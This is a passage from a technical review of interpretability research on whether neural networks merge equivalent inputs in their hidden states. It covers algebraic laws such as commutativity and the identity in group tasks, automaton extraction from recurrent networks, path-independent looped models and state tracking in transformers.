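A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements into a third. One element, called the identity, leaves every other element unchanged, and each element has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The integers from 0 to 99 form a group under addition modulo 100, known as C100. Kvinge and colleagues later trained small transformers and multilayer perceptrons to predict the operation in cyclic groups like this one. They also used symmetric groups, whose elements are the reorderings of a list, and dihedral groups, whose elements are the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon. In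 the symmetric and dihedral groups they used, the order of the elements can change the result, so their tests of commutativity concentrate on the cyclic groups.

Their measure for hidden states is the symmetric representational similarity at layer k:

SRS_k = (1/|S|) · Σ_{(a,b)∈S} cos( v^k_{a,b} , v^k_{b,a} )

Here S is the set of swapped pairs in the test set, and v^k_{a,b} is the hidden state for a+b at layer k. They compared the average over S with the same average over the same-answer control pairs.

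The example network is a transformer with four attention blocks, trained on 80% of the 10,000 sums in C100. Both sums in a test pair were absent from training, so the network could not have memorised their answers. If the split was random, about 200 of the 4,950 possible swapped pairs (a + b and b + a) qualify. Across five random initialisations, swapped sums had more similar hidden states than other sums with the same answer.

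As with any same-answer control, shared operands could still explain the difference. The groups in which order matters could be a better control. In S5, the group of reorderings of five items, about 5% of swapped pairs give the same result. All swapped pairs share both operands, so comparing those that give the same result with those that don't, within one network, would show how much closer a shared answer places expressions that already share operands. It would also show how large a leftover the additive calculation for swapped sums produces when no general law holds.

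Kvinge and colleagues also measured how often a network predicts the same answer for a+b and b+a, right or wrong, and how often it does so for two sums that should be equal. Both rates start high because an untrained network tends to predict one answer for everything. They then fall and rise again to nearly 1 as the network learns the task. The rate for swapped sums falls less and recovers faster, and Kvinge and colleagues take this as a sign that the network may have a separate mechanism for them. In a transformer, though, part of this difference could come from the architecture, which gives a number the same vector on either side of the plus sign.

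The results were much weaker when they removed every sum containing a chosen number from training. Agreement between the two orders fell early in training and never recovered, although it stayed above the 1% that independent guesses among 100 answers would give. That baseline is easy to exceed, because two independent guesses spread evenly over only 20 answers would agree 5% of the time. If 3 is the missing number, 40 is also the only familiar number in both 3+40 and 40+3, so a network that guesses from the familiar number will often give both sums the same answer. This test used only predictions, so it doesn't show whether the hidden states of swapped sums stay close when one number is new.

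Kvinge and colleagues call each of their tests relatively weak evidence on its own. They conclude that the networks learn some notion of commutativity, but not a robust one.

### Six-term sums and artificial operators

Chang and colleagues reset the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, to random values so that it could learn arithmetic only from their data. The network had to answer six-term sums modulo 7, 11 or 13 in a single step. It needed between 10,000 and 20,000 training examples of reordered sums to get more than 99% of new orderings right. That is less than 1% of the roughly 3 million possible sequences of six nonzero terms modulo 13, but between a fifth and two fifths of the 46,656 sequences modulo 7.

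The network did no better on addition than on an artificial operator whose answers are random but, as in addition, don't depend on the order of the terms. Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that the network did not calculate the sums. It could have memorised one answer for each unordered collection of terms, since there are only 462 such collections modulo 7 and 12,376 modulo 13. It would still have to treat different orderings of the same terms as the same collection.

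To see whether the hidden states reflect this, Chang and colleagues measured how much they spread out when the terms change places:

S_std(⊙) = Σ_k std( s_1[k], …, s_m[k] )

S_com(+, ⊙′) = S_std(+) − S_std(⊙′)

The vectors s_1 to s_m are the hidden states for m orderings of the same terms at one layer, and std is the standard deviation of one coordinate across them. ⊙′ is one of three contrast operators for which order matters. The first returns the leftmost term, and the second returns the rightmost. The third counts how often you reach zero as you move from each term to the next, with the numbers arranged in a circle. A negative S_com means that reordering moves the hidden states less under addition than under the contrast operator. S_com became more negative as the training set grew and the network became more accurate.

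Reordering the terms never changes the answer under addition but usually does under the contrast operators, so a network that simply groups expressions by their answers would also get a negative S_com. The counting operator can separate the two explanations because some of its orderings have the same answer. For example, the sequences 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 4, 5, 3, 5, 5, 6 both give 2, while 6, 5, 5, 3, 5, 4 gives 4. If the hidden states for addition were still closer together than those for orderings with the same count, the shared answer could not be the reason. The spread, like Euclidean distance, also depends on the lengths of the vectors.

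Chang and colleagues also prove that a transformer can make its hidden states completely independent of order. It helps to look at how attention works. The new vector at the "=" sign is a weighted average of vectors from other positions:

s = Σ_m α_m v_m

If the weight α_m and the vector v_m depend on which number is at position m, but not on m itself, then reordering the numbers leaves the total unchanged. Inserting a zero and its plus sign also leaves it unchanged if they get no weight. In their proof, Chang and colleagues choose the weights and token vectors by hand so that the invariance holds only for operators that obey the law. This shows that a suitable transformer exists, but not that training produces it. They note that many other settings of the weights could work, and that in practice the hidden states don't have to be identical as long as later layers classify them the same way.

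### Why the results on zero disagree

The two groups reached opposite conclusions about the identity law. Chang and colleagues' network answered sums with an inserted zero almost perfectly after training on about 1,000 such sums. Kvinge and colleagues found no evidence that their networks treated the identity as special.

The experiments set different tasks. When Chang and colleagues tested an equation containing a zero, their training set included the same equation without it. For example, the network might train on 5+2+5+2+3 = 3 modulo 7 and then have to answer 5+2+0+5+2+3. It had also trained on other sums with and without zeros, so it only had to ignore the zero and give an answer it had already learned.

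They measured the effect on hidden states with S_ide, which works like S_com. First they added up the distances between the hidden state for the sum without a zero and the states for the versions with a zero in each possible position:

S_dist(⊙) = Σ_i Σ_k | s_i[k] − s̄[k] |

S_ide(+, ⊙′) = S_dist(+) − S_dist(⊙′)

Here s̄ is the state without the zero and s_i are the states with it. S_ide also became more negative with more training, but it has the same weakness as S_com because inserting a zero can change the answer under the contrast operators.

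Kvinge and colleagues removed some numbers from training altogether, then tested their networks on sums such as 37+0, where 37 was one of the missing numbers. None of the networks could reliably answer 37. This test may be impossible to pass. If a network has separate vectors for inputs and outputs, nothing in its training connects the input "37" with the output "37", so it could learn a perfect rule for copying all the other numbers and still fail.

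Kvinge and colleagues' other test compared accuracy on sums that contain the identity with overall accuracy, and the two rose together throughout training. This test is more informative, but the result might just mean that a special rule for zero isn't worth learning, because only 199 of the 10,000 sums in C100 contain a zero, whereas commutativity applies to all of them. They also could not think of a structure in the hidden states that would correspond to the identity.

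Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, found such a structure in a setting where the identity is more useful. They trained transformers on sequences of facts such as "dc=c", in which each letter stands for an element of a group and the meanings of the letters change from one sequence to the next. The network cannot memorise which letter is the identity, so it has to infer from "dc=c" that d is the identity before it can use the rule to complete "dp=" with p. The identity rule was enough to solve 28.7% of the problems whose answers could not be copied from an earlier fact. The network got 99 to 100% right on sequences designed to test the rule.

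Todd and colleagues then looked at the output of the last attention layer at the "=" sign. Questions that contained the identity formed a separate cluster, whatever the letters or the group. When they pushed the vector for an ordinary question toward this cluster, the network gave about equally high scores to both letters in the question. Another part of the network lowers the score of the letter that earlier facts show to be the identity. So when Todd and colleagues also inserted a false fact that made one letter look like the identity, the network mostly answered with the other letter.

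This is a different kind of closeness from the one a paired-state proximity test measures. The vectors for "dc=" and "dp=" are in the same cluster because the same rule applies to both questions, even though their answers differ. A test that paired "dp=" only with other questions whose answer is p could easily fail to detect this clustering.

### Subgroups, inverses and associativity

Distances between pairs can miss other structure as well. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one, such as the even numbers modulo 100. Kvinge and colleagues trained linear probes to detect from a hidden state whether both operands belonged to a given subgroup, and trained others to do the same for random sets of the same size. The probes generally did much better on the subgroups, especially in later layers, even though the network's training data contained no mention of subgroups.

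The random sets are not a complete control, because the answer helps identify members of a real subgroup but gives little help with a random set of 50 numbers. Two even numbers always have an even sum, so an odd answer means at least one operand was odd. Suppose half of the probe's examples have two even operands and the rest are drawn evenly from the other combinations. A probe given only the answer could predict "both even" whenever the answer was even. It would be right for all of the first half and two thirds of the second, or 83% overall. Training the probe to distinguish two even operands from two odd ones would remove this advantage, because the sum is even in both cases.

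The subgroup results also varied between networks. Transformers that needed more than 100 passes through the training data to learn S5 showed traces of its largest proper subgroup, the reorderings that take an even number of swaps, but those that learned it within 20 to 50 passes did not. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that the slower networks found cleaner solutions. Whatever the reason, networks with the same accuracy can differ in the algebraic structure that a probe can recover.

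Serval tested inverses in SmolLM3-3B, a language model, using sentences such as "The appointment is on Tuesday". Serval fitted separate action maps for moving the weekday forward and back by one, two or three days. Applying the map for one day forward and then the map for one day back should return the original hidden state. Serval scored the error as the squared distance from the original state after the round trip, divided by the squared distance that the single shift really moves it:

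| Layer | Variance in the weekday that a linear readout explains | Variance in the shift that its map explains | Round-trip error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 98% | 0.01 |
| 18 | 92% | 65% | 0.19 |
| 36 (last) | 57% | 12% | 0.41 |

The inverse law holds almost exactly in the early layers and much less well in later ones. A low round-trip error is not enough to show that the law holds, because a map that does nothing would score a perfect 0 and would also commute with every other map. At the last layer, the maps explain so little of the shift that the error of 0.41 may understate how badly the law fails.

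Associativity seems to be harder to learn. Todd and colleagues built sequences in which the network could find an answer by chaining facts. For instance, if gd=y, xg=f and fd=z, then xy must be z, because x(gd) equals (xg)d. The network got only 60.2% of these right when given 50 facts and 56.5% when given 100. Of the skills they tracked, this one improved last during training. They did not look for an associative mechanism inside the network, so the result is about its answers, not its hidden states.

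### Commutative answers from different hidden states

A network can use commutativity without storing a+b and b+a in nearly the same place. Todd and colleagues traced most of their network's use of the law to a single attention head, a component that copies information from one position to another. When the network completes "xy=" and the sequence contains "yx=z", the head finds that earlier fact and copies z. The network got 98 to 99% of such questions right. But even when x and y don't commute and z is wrong, the head copies z more than 97% of the time. This is a lookup rule, and it doesn't require the two questions to have similar hidden states before the lookup.

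Language models can also fail to follow the commutative law. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, tested Gemma-2-2b, a small language model, on sums of two numbers with one to eight digits each. For each combination of lengths, Sun removed the connections inside the model one at a time and recorded how much its performance changed. The model relied on a different pattern of connections when the longer number came first than when it came second. It was generally more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20%.

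Sun concludes that the model doesn't respect commutativity. The gap in accuracy supports this more directly than the difference in connections, because a model that applied the law consistently should not get one order right and the other wrong. The connections might differ only because swapping a long and a short number changes the position of every digit, and the model needs different connections to find them.

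It would be natural to expect better models to represent different orderings more alike, but Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, found the opposite. Tao gave 16 language models rules such as F(3)=7 and G(7)=−2, mixed with irrelevant ones, and asked for values such as G(F(3)). The order of the rules makes no difference to the answer. Each of 100 problems appeared in the same 50 orders, and Tao measured how distinctly a model represents the orders:

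SNR = [ (1/P) · Σ_p ‖μ_p − μ‖² ] / [ (1/PT) · Σ_p Σ_t ‖h_{t,p} − μ_p‖² ]

Here h_{t,p} is the hidden state for problem t in order p, averaged over all tokens in the prompt. The vector μ_p is the average for order p over all problems, μ is the overall average, P is the number of orders and T is the number of problems. Tao also adds a small constant to the denominator to keep it above zero. The score is high when the averages for different orders are far apart compared with the variation between problems that share an order.

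Models with higher scores tended to be more accurate. Across the 16 models, the rank correlation was 0.86 and 0.73 for two-step problems and 0.62 for three-step problems. After Tao controlled for model size, the correlation remained significant for two-step problems but not for three-step problems (0.47, p = 0.078).

So a model can answer correctly without discarding the order of the rules. But the result doesn't show that keeping the order helps, and the score could also rise because a model represents different problems more similarly. Tao's averages over the whole prompt don't rule out that the hidden states for different orders converge at the final position, where the model begins its answer.

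## Do recurrent networks merge histories that lead to the same state?

Recurrent networks are easier to test than transformers because their current hidden state is all they retain of the past. (In an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, the vector has to include a second set of numbers, the "cell state", which the network also carries forward.)

If a finite automaton can perform the task, the experimenter can also obtain the correct equivalence classes. They run the smallest such automaton alongside the network and label each hidden state with the automaton's state at that point. Two histories are then equivalent in the Myhill–Nerode sense exactly when they have the same label.

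### Clusters in trained networks: a study from 2023

Researchers who extracted automata from recurrent networks often assumed that equivalent histories produce clusters of similar hidden states. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, called this the clustering hypothesis and tested it on 59 tasks, five from earlier literature and 54 from randomly generated automata with up to 12 states. For each task they trained 24 networks of four types and three sizes. Two types were Elman networks, the simplest recurrent design, with different activation functions. The other two were LSTMs and GRUs, which have gates that control what the network keeps from one step to the next. Of the 1,416 networks, 1,350 reached at least 80% accuracy, and each supplied roughly 10,000 hidden states.

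Linear classifiers could usually tell the automaton states apart. Logistic regression labelled every hidden state correctly in 91% of the networks, and a second linear method did so in 74%. But these classifiers learn from the correct labels. The clustering hypothesis predicts that the groups should be visible without labels, so Muškardin and colleagues also ran standard clustering algorithms and scored each cluster by its ambiguity:

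amb(k) = − Σ_q p_q · log_|Q| p_q

Here p_q is the share of vectors in cluster k that belong to automaton state q, and |Q| is the number of states. The score is 0 if all the vectors come from one state and 1 if they are split equally among all the states. In the parity task, a cluster of eight "even" vectors and two "odd" ones would score 0.72.

K-means divides vectors into a number of clusters that the experimenter chooses. Ambiguity was low only when there were at least four times as many clusters as automaton states. With eight times as many, k-means separated the automaton states perfectly in 58% of the networks. Ambiguity averaged 0.018 at that setting, but the worst case was 0.67.

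Another algorithm, mean shift, scored perfectly on 99% of the networks at its finest setting. However, it sometimes found 1,500 clusters among about 2,500 vectors, and a cluster with only one vector cannot be ambiguous. The score penalises mixing automaton states in one cluster but not splitting one state among many clusters. These results are therefore better evidence that networks separate inequivalent histories than that they merge equivalent ones.

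### Separable but not close

A network that Muškardin and colleagues built by hand shows how the two can come apart. They set its weights so that it imitates an automaton exactly, and its hidden states form one cluster for each transition, not one for each automaton state. Suppose a parity network of this kind has four units, each of which is on only when the network has just made a particular transition:

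| String | Last transition | Hidden state | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | odd to even, on a 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | even |
| 00 | even to even, on a 0 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | even |
| 10 | odd to odd, on a 0 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | odd |
| 01 | even to odd, on a 1 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | odd |

Adding the first two coordinates and subtracting the last two gives 1 for even strings and −1 for odd ones, so a linear probe can recover parity perfectly. But every pair of vectors in the table is √2 apart, so a proximity test on these four strings would have an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance. The test would succeed if the equivalent pairs also shared their last transition, as 00 and 110 do. Experimenters testing recurrent networks should therefore report results for pairs with the same last symbol separately from results for pairs with different ones.

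Trained networks may do something similar, which would explain why k-means needed so many clusters, though other kinds of redundancy would have the same effect. Muškardin and colleagues also added noise to the hand-built weights and trained the networks from there. With eight times as many clusters as automaton states, k-means was perfect in 90 of the 95 networks that reached full accuracy. Part of this improvement over 58% probably comes from counting only fully accurate networks, because the first experiment included some that were only 80% accurate. In the training runs they plotted, clusters became less ambiguous as accuracy rose, with rank correlations between −0.87 and −0.96.

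Of the network types, GRUs formed the clearest clusters and Elman networks with ReLU units formed the most ambiguous ones. Muškardin and colleagues suggest that this is because ReLU activations have no upper limit, whereas the tanh function used in the other Elman networks pushes activations toward −1 or 1.

### Extracting an automaton by merging: a method from 2022

A clustering algorithm uses only the positions of the vectors. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, also use the network's outputs. Their method starts with a prefix tree, an automaton with one state for each distinct prefix of the strings in a sample. For the strings 11, 10 and 00, the tree has six states: the empty string, 1, 0, 11, 10 and 00. Each state has a label, which records whether the network accepts or rejects that prefix, and a vector, which is the network's hidden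 state after reading it.

The algorithm then goes through pairs of tree states and merges two of them if they meet both of these conditions:

1. Consistency: the network accepts both strings or rejects both.
2. Similarity: the cosine similarity of the two hidden states is greater than 1 − κ, where κ is a small number that the experimenter chooses.

The merged state keeps the transitions of both original states. Suppose the network accepts strings with an even number of 1s and gives 11 nearly the same vector as the empty string. Merging their states creates a loop in which one 1 leads to the "odd" state and another leads back to the start. Loops let the automaton process strings of any length, whereas the tree could process only the strings in the sample. A standard algorithm then removes any redundant states without changing which strings the automaton accepts.

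Consistency is much weaker than equivalence because it checks only the immediate decision. One of the test tasks is to accept only repetitions of "ab", such as ab and abab. The strings a and b are both rejected, but adding symbols can turn a into an accepted string and can't do the same for b. Only the similarity condition can prevent the two from being merged. When Merrill and Tsilivis set κ to 0.5, the algorithm merged too much and produced an automaton that accepts only the empty string. With κ at 0.01, the automaton was correct but had many redundant states, and the last step reduced it to the two states that the task needs.

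A fixed cosine threshold of 0.99 can be justified here, although such thresholds are usually hard to justify. In the limit of very large weights, every unit of a tanh network is either −1 or 1. Two different vectors of 100 units then differ in at least one place, so their cosine similarity is at most (99 − 1)/100 = 0.98, and a threshold of 0.99 merges only identical vectors. Trained networks only come close to this limit, so the argument holds approximately.

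Merrill and Tsilivis tested the method on the Tomita languages, a benchmark of seven rules for strings of two symbols. Using 300 strings per language, they recovered the correct automaton every time for the first six. For the seventh, which allows at most four alternating blocks of b's and a's, they recovered the correct automaton in three of five attempts, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. A k-means method also succeeded on the first six but was only 57% accurate on the seventh.

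The last step would hide any redundancy, so a correct automaton does not show that the network merges equivalent histories. The number of states before that step is more informative. For the first six languages, the networks reached 100% accuracy within one or two epochs (passes through the training data), and the number of states tended to fall as training continued, with some sharp rises. On the sixth language, extracting the correct automaton from the same network also took far fewer strings after 20 epochs than after two. Merrill and Tsilivis call this "implicit merging".

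The count probably fell because equivalent histories moved closer together after the network's answers had stopped improving. It would also fall if all the hidden states became more alike, but then the algorithm should have started to merge inequivalent strings, and the automata should have become less accurate.

### From a tree to a finite machine

In 2025, Van Rossem and Saxe developed a theory of why training would merge states once a network's answers are right, and tested it on the parity task. They trained a network of 100 ReLU units on all strings of up to ten symbols and extracted an automaton after every epoch. They counted two hidden states as one if the distance between them was less than 1% of the standard deviation of the hidden states.

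The initial weights are small and give all strings similar vectors, so the automaton begins with a few states. It then grows into a complete tree with a separate state for every training string, which means the network has in effect memorised a table. Around the time the training error reaches zero, states start to merge, until every transition leads to a state that already exists. The error on longer strings then drops suddenly, at all the tested lengths at once. The trained network was still accurate on strings of 10,000 symbols.

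Merging would let a network trained on strings of up to ten symbols handle longer ones. Suppose that every ten-symbol string has merged with a shorter string of the same parity. When the network reads an eleventh symbol, its state is the same as if it had read that symbol after the shorter string. That combined string has at most ten symbols, so it was in the training data and the network gets it right. The same argument covers twelve symbols, thirteen, and so on. It assumes that merged vectors are equal, when they are only very close, but the test on long strings suggests that the small differences do not build up.

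The theory assumes that the output is a continuous function of the hidden state, so nearby hidden states get similar outputs. Suppose that 11 and 00 have nearby vectors and the network already answers "even" for 11 but not for 00. Moving the vector for 00 toward the vector for 11 then improves the answer for 00. Training by gradient descent, which adjusts the network in the direction that reduces the error fastest, will often make that move. Moving a nearby vector for 10 toward the vector for 11 would increase the error, because 10 needs the opposite answer.

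To turn this into an equation, van Rossem and Saxe treat the two hidden states as vectors that training can move freely. They approximate the network's response to each continuation with a linear function. The squared distance between the two vectors at the end of training is then

D = A/2 + √( A²/4 + B² )

with A = D₀ − r·N·S and B² = r·N·T

where

- D₀ is the squared distance at the start of training;
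- r is how fast the hidden states learn relative to the outputs;
- N is the number of continuations in the training data;
- S is the average squared difference between the two initial outputs, divided by D₀;
- T is the average squared difference between the two correct outputs.

If the two histories ever require different outputs, T and D are both positive, so the two vectors cannot merge. If they always require the same output, T is zero and the formula reduces to D = A when A is positive and D = 0 otherwise. For example, if D₀ is 1 and r·N·S is 1.5, the vectors merge. If r·N·S is 0.4 instead, they end up with a squared distance of 0.6, even though the histories are equivalent.

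Small initial weights make the second condition easier to meet. Suppose that each new symbol initially shrinks differences between hidden states by a factor G, which is less than 1. Van Rossem and Saxe show that equivalent histories then merge roughly when

C < N · G^(n−m)

Here m is the length of the shorter history, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and C is an unknown constant that depends on the network. Because G is less than 1, the right-hand side grows with m, so long histories should merge before short ones. Long histories also have fewer continuations within the ten-symbol limit, which works against merging, but if G is small this effect is weaker than the growth with m. With G at 0.1, lengthening the histories by one symbol multiplies G^(n−m) by ten and only about halves N.

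### How well the theory fits

The experiments agree with the theory's main predictions. All 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every possible future output. A network with almost no training error is very likely to produce this result, because it would get at least one string wrong if it gave nearly the same vector to an even string and an odd one.

Some equivalent pairs merge, but most may not. The 2,046 non-empty strings of up to ten symbols form about 1.05 million pairs with the same parity. If the merged pairs all come from one network, only about a tenth of the equivalent pairs merged. Short histories did not merge, as the theory predicts, but neither did many longer ones. Van Rossem and Saxe suggest that some pairs never came close enough during training to merge. The network can still generalise if enough pairs merge to close all the loops.

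The theory also predicts a sharp boundary between networks that merge histories and networks that keep the tree. Van Rossem and Saxe varied the size of the training set and of the initial weights. Every network fitted its training data, but those with too little data or too large initial weights kept the tree and did no better than chance on strings of 100 symbols. Accuracy jumped to 100% once the networks crossed the boundary. The boundary's position has to be found by experiment because C is unknown.

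The basic equation doesn't explain why the tree appears first, because it predicts that equivalent pairs that merge move steadily closer. Van Rossem and Saxe studied a version in which the two vectors can move at different speeds. The network applies the update rule more times to a longer string, so each change to the weights should move that string's vector further. The two vectors can then move apart before they merge. In the trained networks, pairs with a larger difference in length were indeed more likely to do this.

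They also checked that the hidden states were not all just moving closer together, which would have put more pairs under a fixed distance threshold. The average distance between hidden states never fell during training. This is a useful control for any claim that training brings equivalent histories together.

The results were similar with tanh units and on tasks from random automata with up to seven states. A one-layer transformer trained on subtraction modulo 96 behaved differently. Its attention patterns first became more distinct and then merged, but its hidden states showed no clear merging. The transformer result depends heavily on the distance threshold, because much larger or smaller values kept the number of states constant throughout training.

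### Networks that repeat one block until they settle

Recurrence can also run through depth instead of time. A network of this kind reads the whole input x at once and applies the same block to its hidden state z again and again:

z_{t+1} = f(x, z_t)

If z stops changing, it has reached a fixed point. The starting value z₀ is arbitrary, often a vector of zeros or random noise, so we can also ask whether different starting points merge into the same end state for the same input.

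In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) call a network "path independent" if it approaches the same final state from any starting vector. The path here is the route from the starting vector, not a sequence of inputs. For example, the rule z → (z + 1)/2 is path independent because it approaches 1 from any starting number, but z → z + 1 isn't, because different starting numbers stay the same distance apart.

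Their measure, the asymptotic alignment score, is itself a paired-state comparison. They run the network on two inputs from the usual starting point and record both end states. Then they run it again on each input, but start from the end state of the other. The score is the average cosine similarity between the first and second end states for the same input. They also searched for the starting points that would lower the score the most:

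| Task | Alignment score | Accuracy | Score from the worst start | Accuracy from the worst start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, path-dependent network | 0.32 | 87% | 0.09 | 0% |
| Mazes, path-independent network | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Running parity, path-dependent network | 0.62 | 67% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Running parity, path-independent network | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

These tests used larger problems than training did, with mazes of 13 by 13 cells instead of 9 by 9 and strings of 64 bits instead of 32. Across many networks, higher scores correlated with better accuracy on harder problems when the network could run for more steps.

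Anil and colleagues retrained 12 parity networks to test whether path independence causes the improvement. In one version, they started half of the training examples from random noise, which raised both the path independence score and the accuracy. In another, they penalised the network when different starting points led to similar end states, and both measures fell. The second result makes it less likely that random starts helped for some other reason.

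The score has no control pair, so a network that ignored its input and always ended at the same vector would score a perfect 1. High accuracy rules out that extreme case, but the cosine similarity between end states for different inputs would be a proper baseline.

Path independence is also different from merging equivalent histories. A network that reads a parity string one symbol at a time must not be path independent, because starting from "odd" instead of "even" has to reverse the answer. The repeated-block network can reach the same end state from different starting points because it receives the whole string again at every step. Testing whether it merges equivalent histories would require comparing its end states for different inputs that require the same output.

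Looped language models, which apply the same transformer layers several times before predicting the next token, have renewed interest in these questions. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four of them on 256 maths problems and measured how far the hidden states after each loop were from those after 128 loops. The hidden states of Huginn, Parcae and a modified Llama settled quickly, while Ouro's kept drifting. In the models that settle, each layer has its own fixed point, so the hidden state repeats the same cycle in every loop. Experimenters should therefore compare hidden states from the same layer.

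The three models that settle receive the original input again at every loop, but Ouro does not. Blayney and colleagues tested this difference in randomly initialised models. Most designs were stable when the input was added back in, but none were without it. In one unstable design, the hidden states grew without limit, so each new step changed their direction less and less. This made the cosine similarity between them high, and the design looked as if it had converged.

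Part of the explanation comes from a simplified update, z_{t+1} = A·z_t + B·e, where e is the input and A and B are matrices. Two starting points that differ by d will differ by A^t·d after t loops. This difference shrinks toward zero if the spectral radius of A, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. In the modified Llama it is 0.48, and 0.48⁸ is about 0.003, so eight loops would remove nearly all of a difference along the slowest-fading direction. Without the repeated input, A is the identity matrix and the difference never fades. But the simplification leaves out the nonlinear part of the block, which could still send different starting points to different end states. Measuring the distance between a model's state and its own later state can't rule this out, because a model with several fixed points would also converge from each start. The direct test would be to start the same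 prompt from different random vectors and compare the end states.

*Solve the Loop* (2026) notes that performance degrades when a model runs for a different number of loops than in training. Blayney and colleagues found preliminary evidence that this depends on the model's stability, since their unstable models failed when run for more loops than in training.

The number of loops also affects any comparison of hidden states. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts a token in Huginn as converged once its hidden state changes by less than 2% per loop. Tokens in the same text converge after different numbers of loops, and later tokens can converge before earlier ones. The number of loops a token needs correlates only weakly with its position (0.14). Two equivalent prompts could therefore have different hidden states after a fixed number of loops just because one has not converged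 yet.

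## Do transformers give equivalent histories the same hidden state?

Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer can look back at earlier tokens. It can therefore give two equivalent histories quite different hidden states and recompute the current state whenever an answer depends on it.

### Recomputing the state from earlier tokens

In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained recurrent networks and transformers on the same counting task. The input is 1 to 20 items followed by a trigger token, and the network must produce one response for each item and then an end token. If D is an item, T the trigger and R a response, the histories DDDTRR and DDTR are equivalent, because both require one more response and then the end token.

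In the main version of the task, the recurrent networks kept a count that rose with each item and fell with each response. Grant and colleagues found the directions in the hidden state that held this count and copied the values along those directions from one sequence into another. The networks then produced the number of responses that the copied count implied.

For two-layer transformers, the researchers replaced the whole vector at the latest position, after the first layer, with the vector from another sequence. If a transformer stored its count there, it should have continued as if it were in the other sequence. But the transformers continued the original sequence in 96.4% of trials, and in 94.9% when filler tokens made position a poor guide to the count, because they recomputed the answer at every step.

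A two-layer transformer can update a count one token at a time for only two updates, because attention can read only from the layer below, so it has to compute longer counts another way. With token-by-token updates, the count at the tenth token would need the count at the ninth from one layer down, which would need the count at the eighth from the layer below that.

Recomputation doesn't rule out close hidden states, since two positions that work out the same answer might both store it. But they can also store different numbers and still behave correctly. Suppose that a one-layer transformer gives every token equal attention, that items contribute +1 and responses −1, and that we leave out the trigger. Attention computes an average, not a sum, so the result is

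(items − responses) / (items + responses)

DDDRR gives 1/5 and DDR gives 1/3, although one response remains in both cases. When no responses remain, the result is 0 for a sequence of any length, so the transformer can still stop at the right moment. Grant and colleagues found evidence of such a mechanism in a trained one-layer transformer. By adding an extra token's contribution to the attention average, they could move the end token with 100% accuracy.

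### Combining steps layer by layer

A transformer can also compute a state without updating it one step at a time. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers to give the order of three or five objects after each of 100 rearrangements.

Three objects start in the order 123. F swaps the front two, and B swaps the back two. The sequence FBFB changes the order to 213, 231, 321 and finally 312. BFFF also ends at 312, so the two histories are equivalent.

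The associative algorithm relies on the fact that you can group the steps of a sequence without changing the result. In the first layer, each position combines its own step with the one before. The second layer combines two such pairs and so covers four steps, and each further layer doubles the number. Seven layers are enough for 100 steps. In an idealised version, the last position would hold the following:

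| Layer | After FBFB | After BFFF |
|---|---|---|
| Input | last step: swap the back two | last step: swap the front two |
| 1 | last two steps: move the first object to the end | last two steps: no change |
| 2 | all four steps: 123 becomes 312 | all four steps: 123 becomes 312 |

A paired-state test would find the hidden states of these two histories close only from layer 2 onward. In layer 1, the vector encodes what the last two steps do, which isn't enough to determine the current order. Longer equivalent histories reach close states only in later layers, so a test at one fixed layer may find close states for short histories but not for long ones.

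The parity-associative algorithm first finds the parity of the current order. You can build any rearrangement from swaps, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd, which is the same no matter which swaps you use. The transformer adds up the parities of the steps, which takes a few layers however many steps there are. Knowing the parity leaves three of the six possible orders, and the transformer finds the right one by combining steps in pairs, as before.

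Under this algorithm, FBFB and BFFF would share a parity component from an early layer. FFFF would share it too, even though it leads back to 123. Control pairs therefore need to match in parity, or the test may detect only the parity shortcut.

Li and colleagues fitted linear probes at every layer. In all the models, the accuracy of the probe for the current order rose roughly exponentially with depth, as the doubling predicts. A probe could read parity from an early or middle layer in some models, but only from the last layer or not at all in others.

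An intervention divided the models in the same way. Li and colleagues changed the first step of a sequence, restored the original hidden states at all positions up to a chosen one, and checked whether the original answer came back. In deeper layers, they could restore a longer stretch of early positions without any effect, because later positions had already taken up the information. In the models with early parity, restoring the states in one region brought back part of the answer but not its parity. Li and colleagues caution that each algorithm must produce its patterns, but that finding them doesn't prove a model uses the algorithm.

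Near the last layer of the parity-first models, the hidden states for the six orders of three objects formed a triangular prism. One direction separated even orders from odd ones, and the plane across it contained three clusters. This is good evidence that each order has its own location in those directions. It doesn't show how far apart two histories with the same order are in the full vector, which may also hold traces of the steps that led to that order.

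The algorithm a transformer learned depended on its architecture and starting weights, and sometimes just on the order of the training data. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had already been trained on text and the parity-first one if they hadn't. The purely associative models generally performed better on longer sequences.

### Merging too much

Some transformers never learn more than the shortcut. On the three-object task, Zhang and Li's four-layer transformers gave an order with the right parity 99.9% of the time from the 17th step onward, but the exact order only a third of the time. In their 12-state task, the models likewise identified the right class of four states but guessed among the four.

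These classes are cosets. To form one, start with a subgroup H of the rearrangements. The coset of a rearrangement q contains every result of applying a member of H first and then q. If H is the set of even rearrangements, there are two cosets, the even orders and the odd orders. If H contains only F and "no change", there are three:

| Coset | What its orders have in common |
|---|---|
| 123, 213 | object 3 is last |
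| 132, 231 | object 3 is in the middle |
| 312, 321 | object 3 is first |

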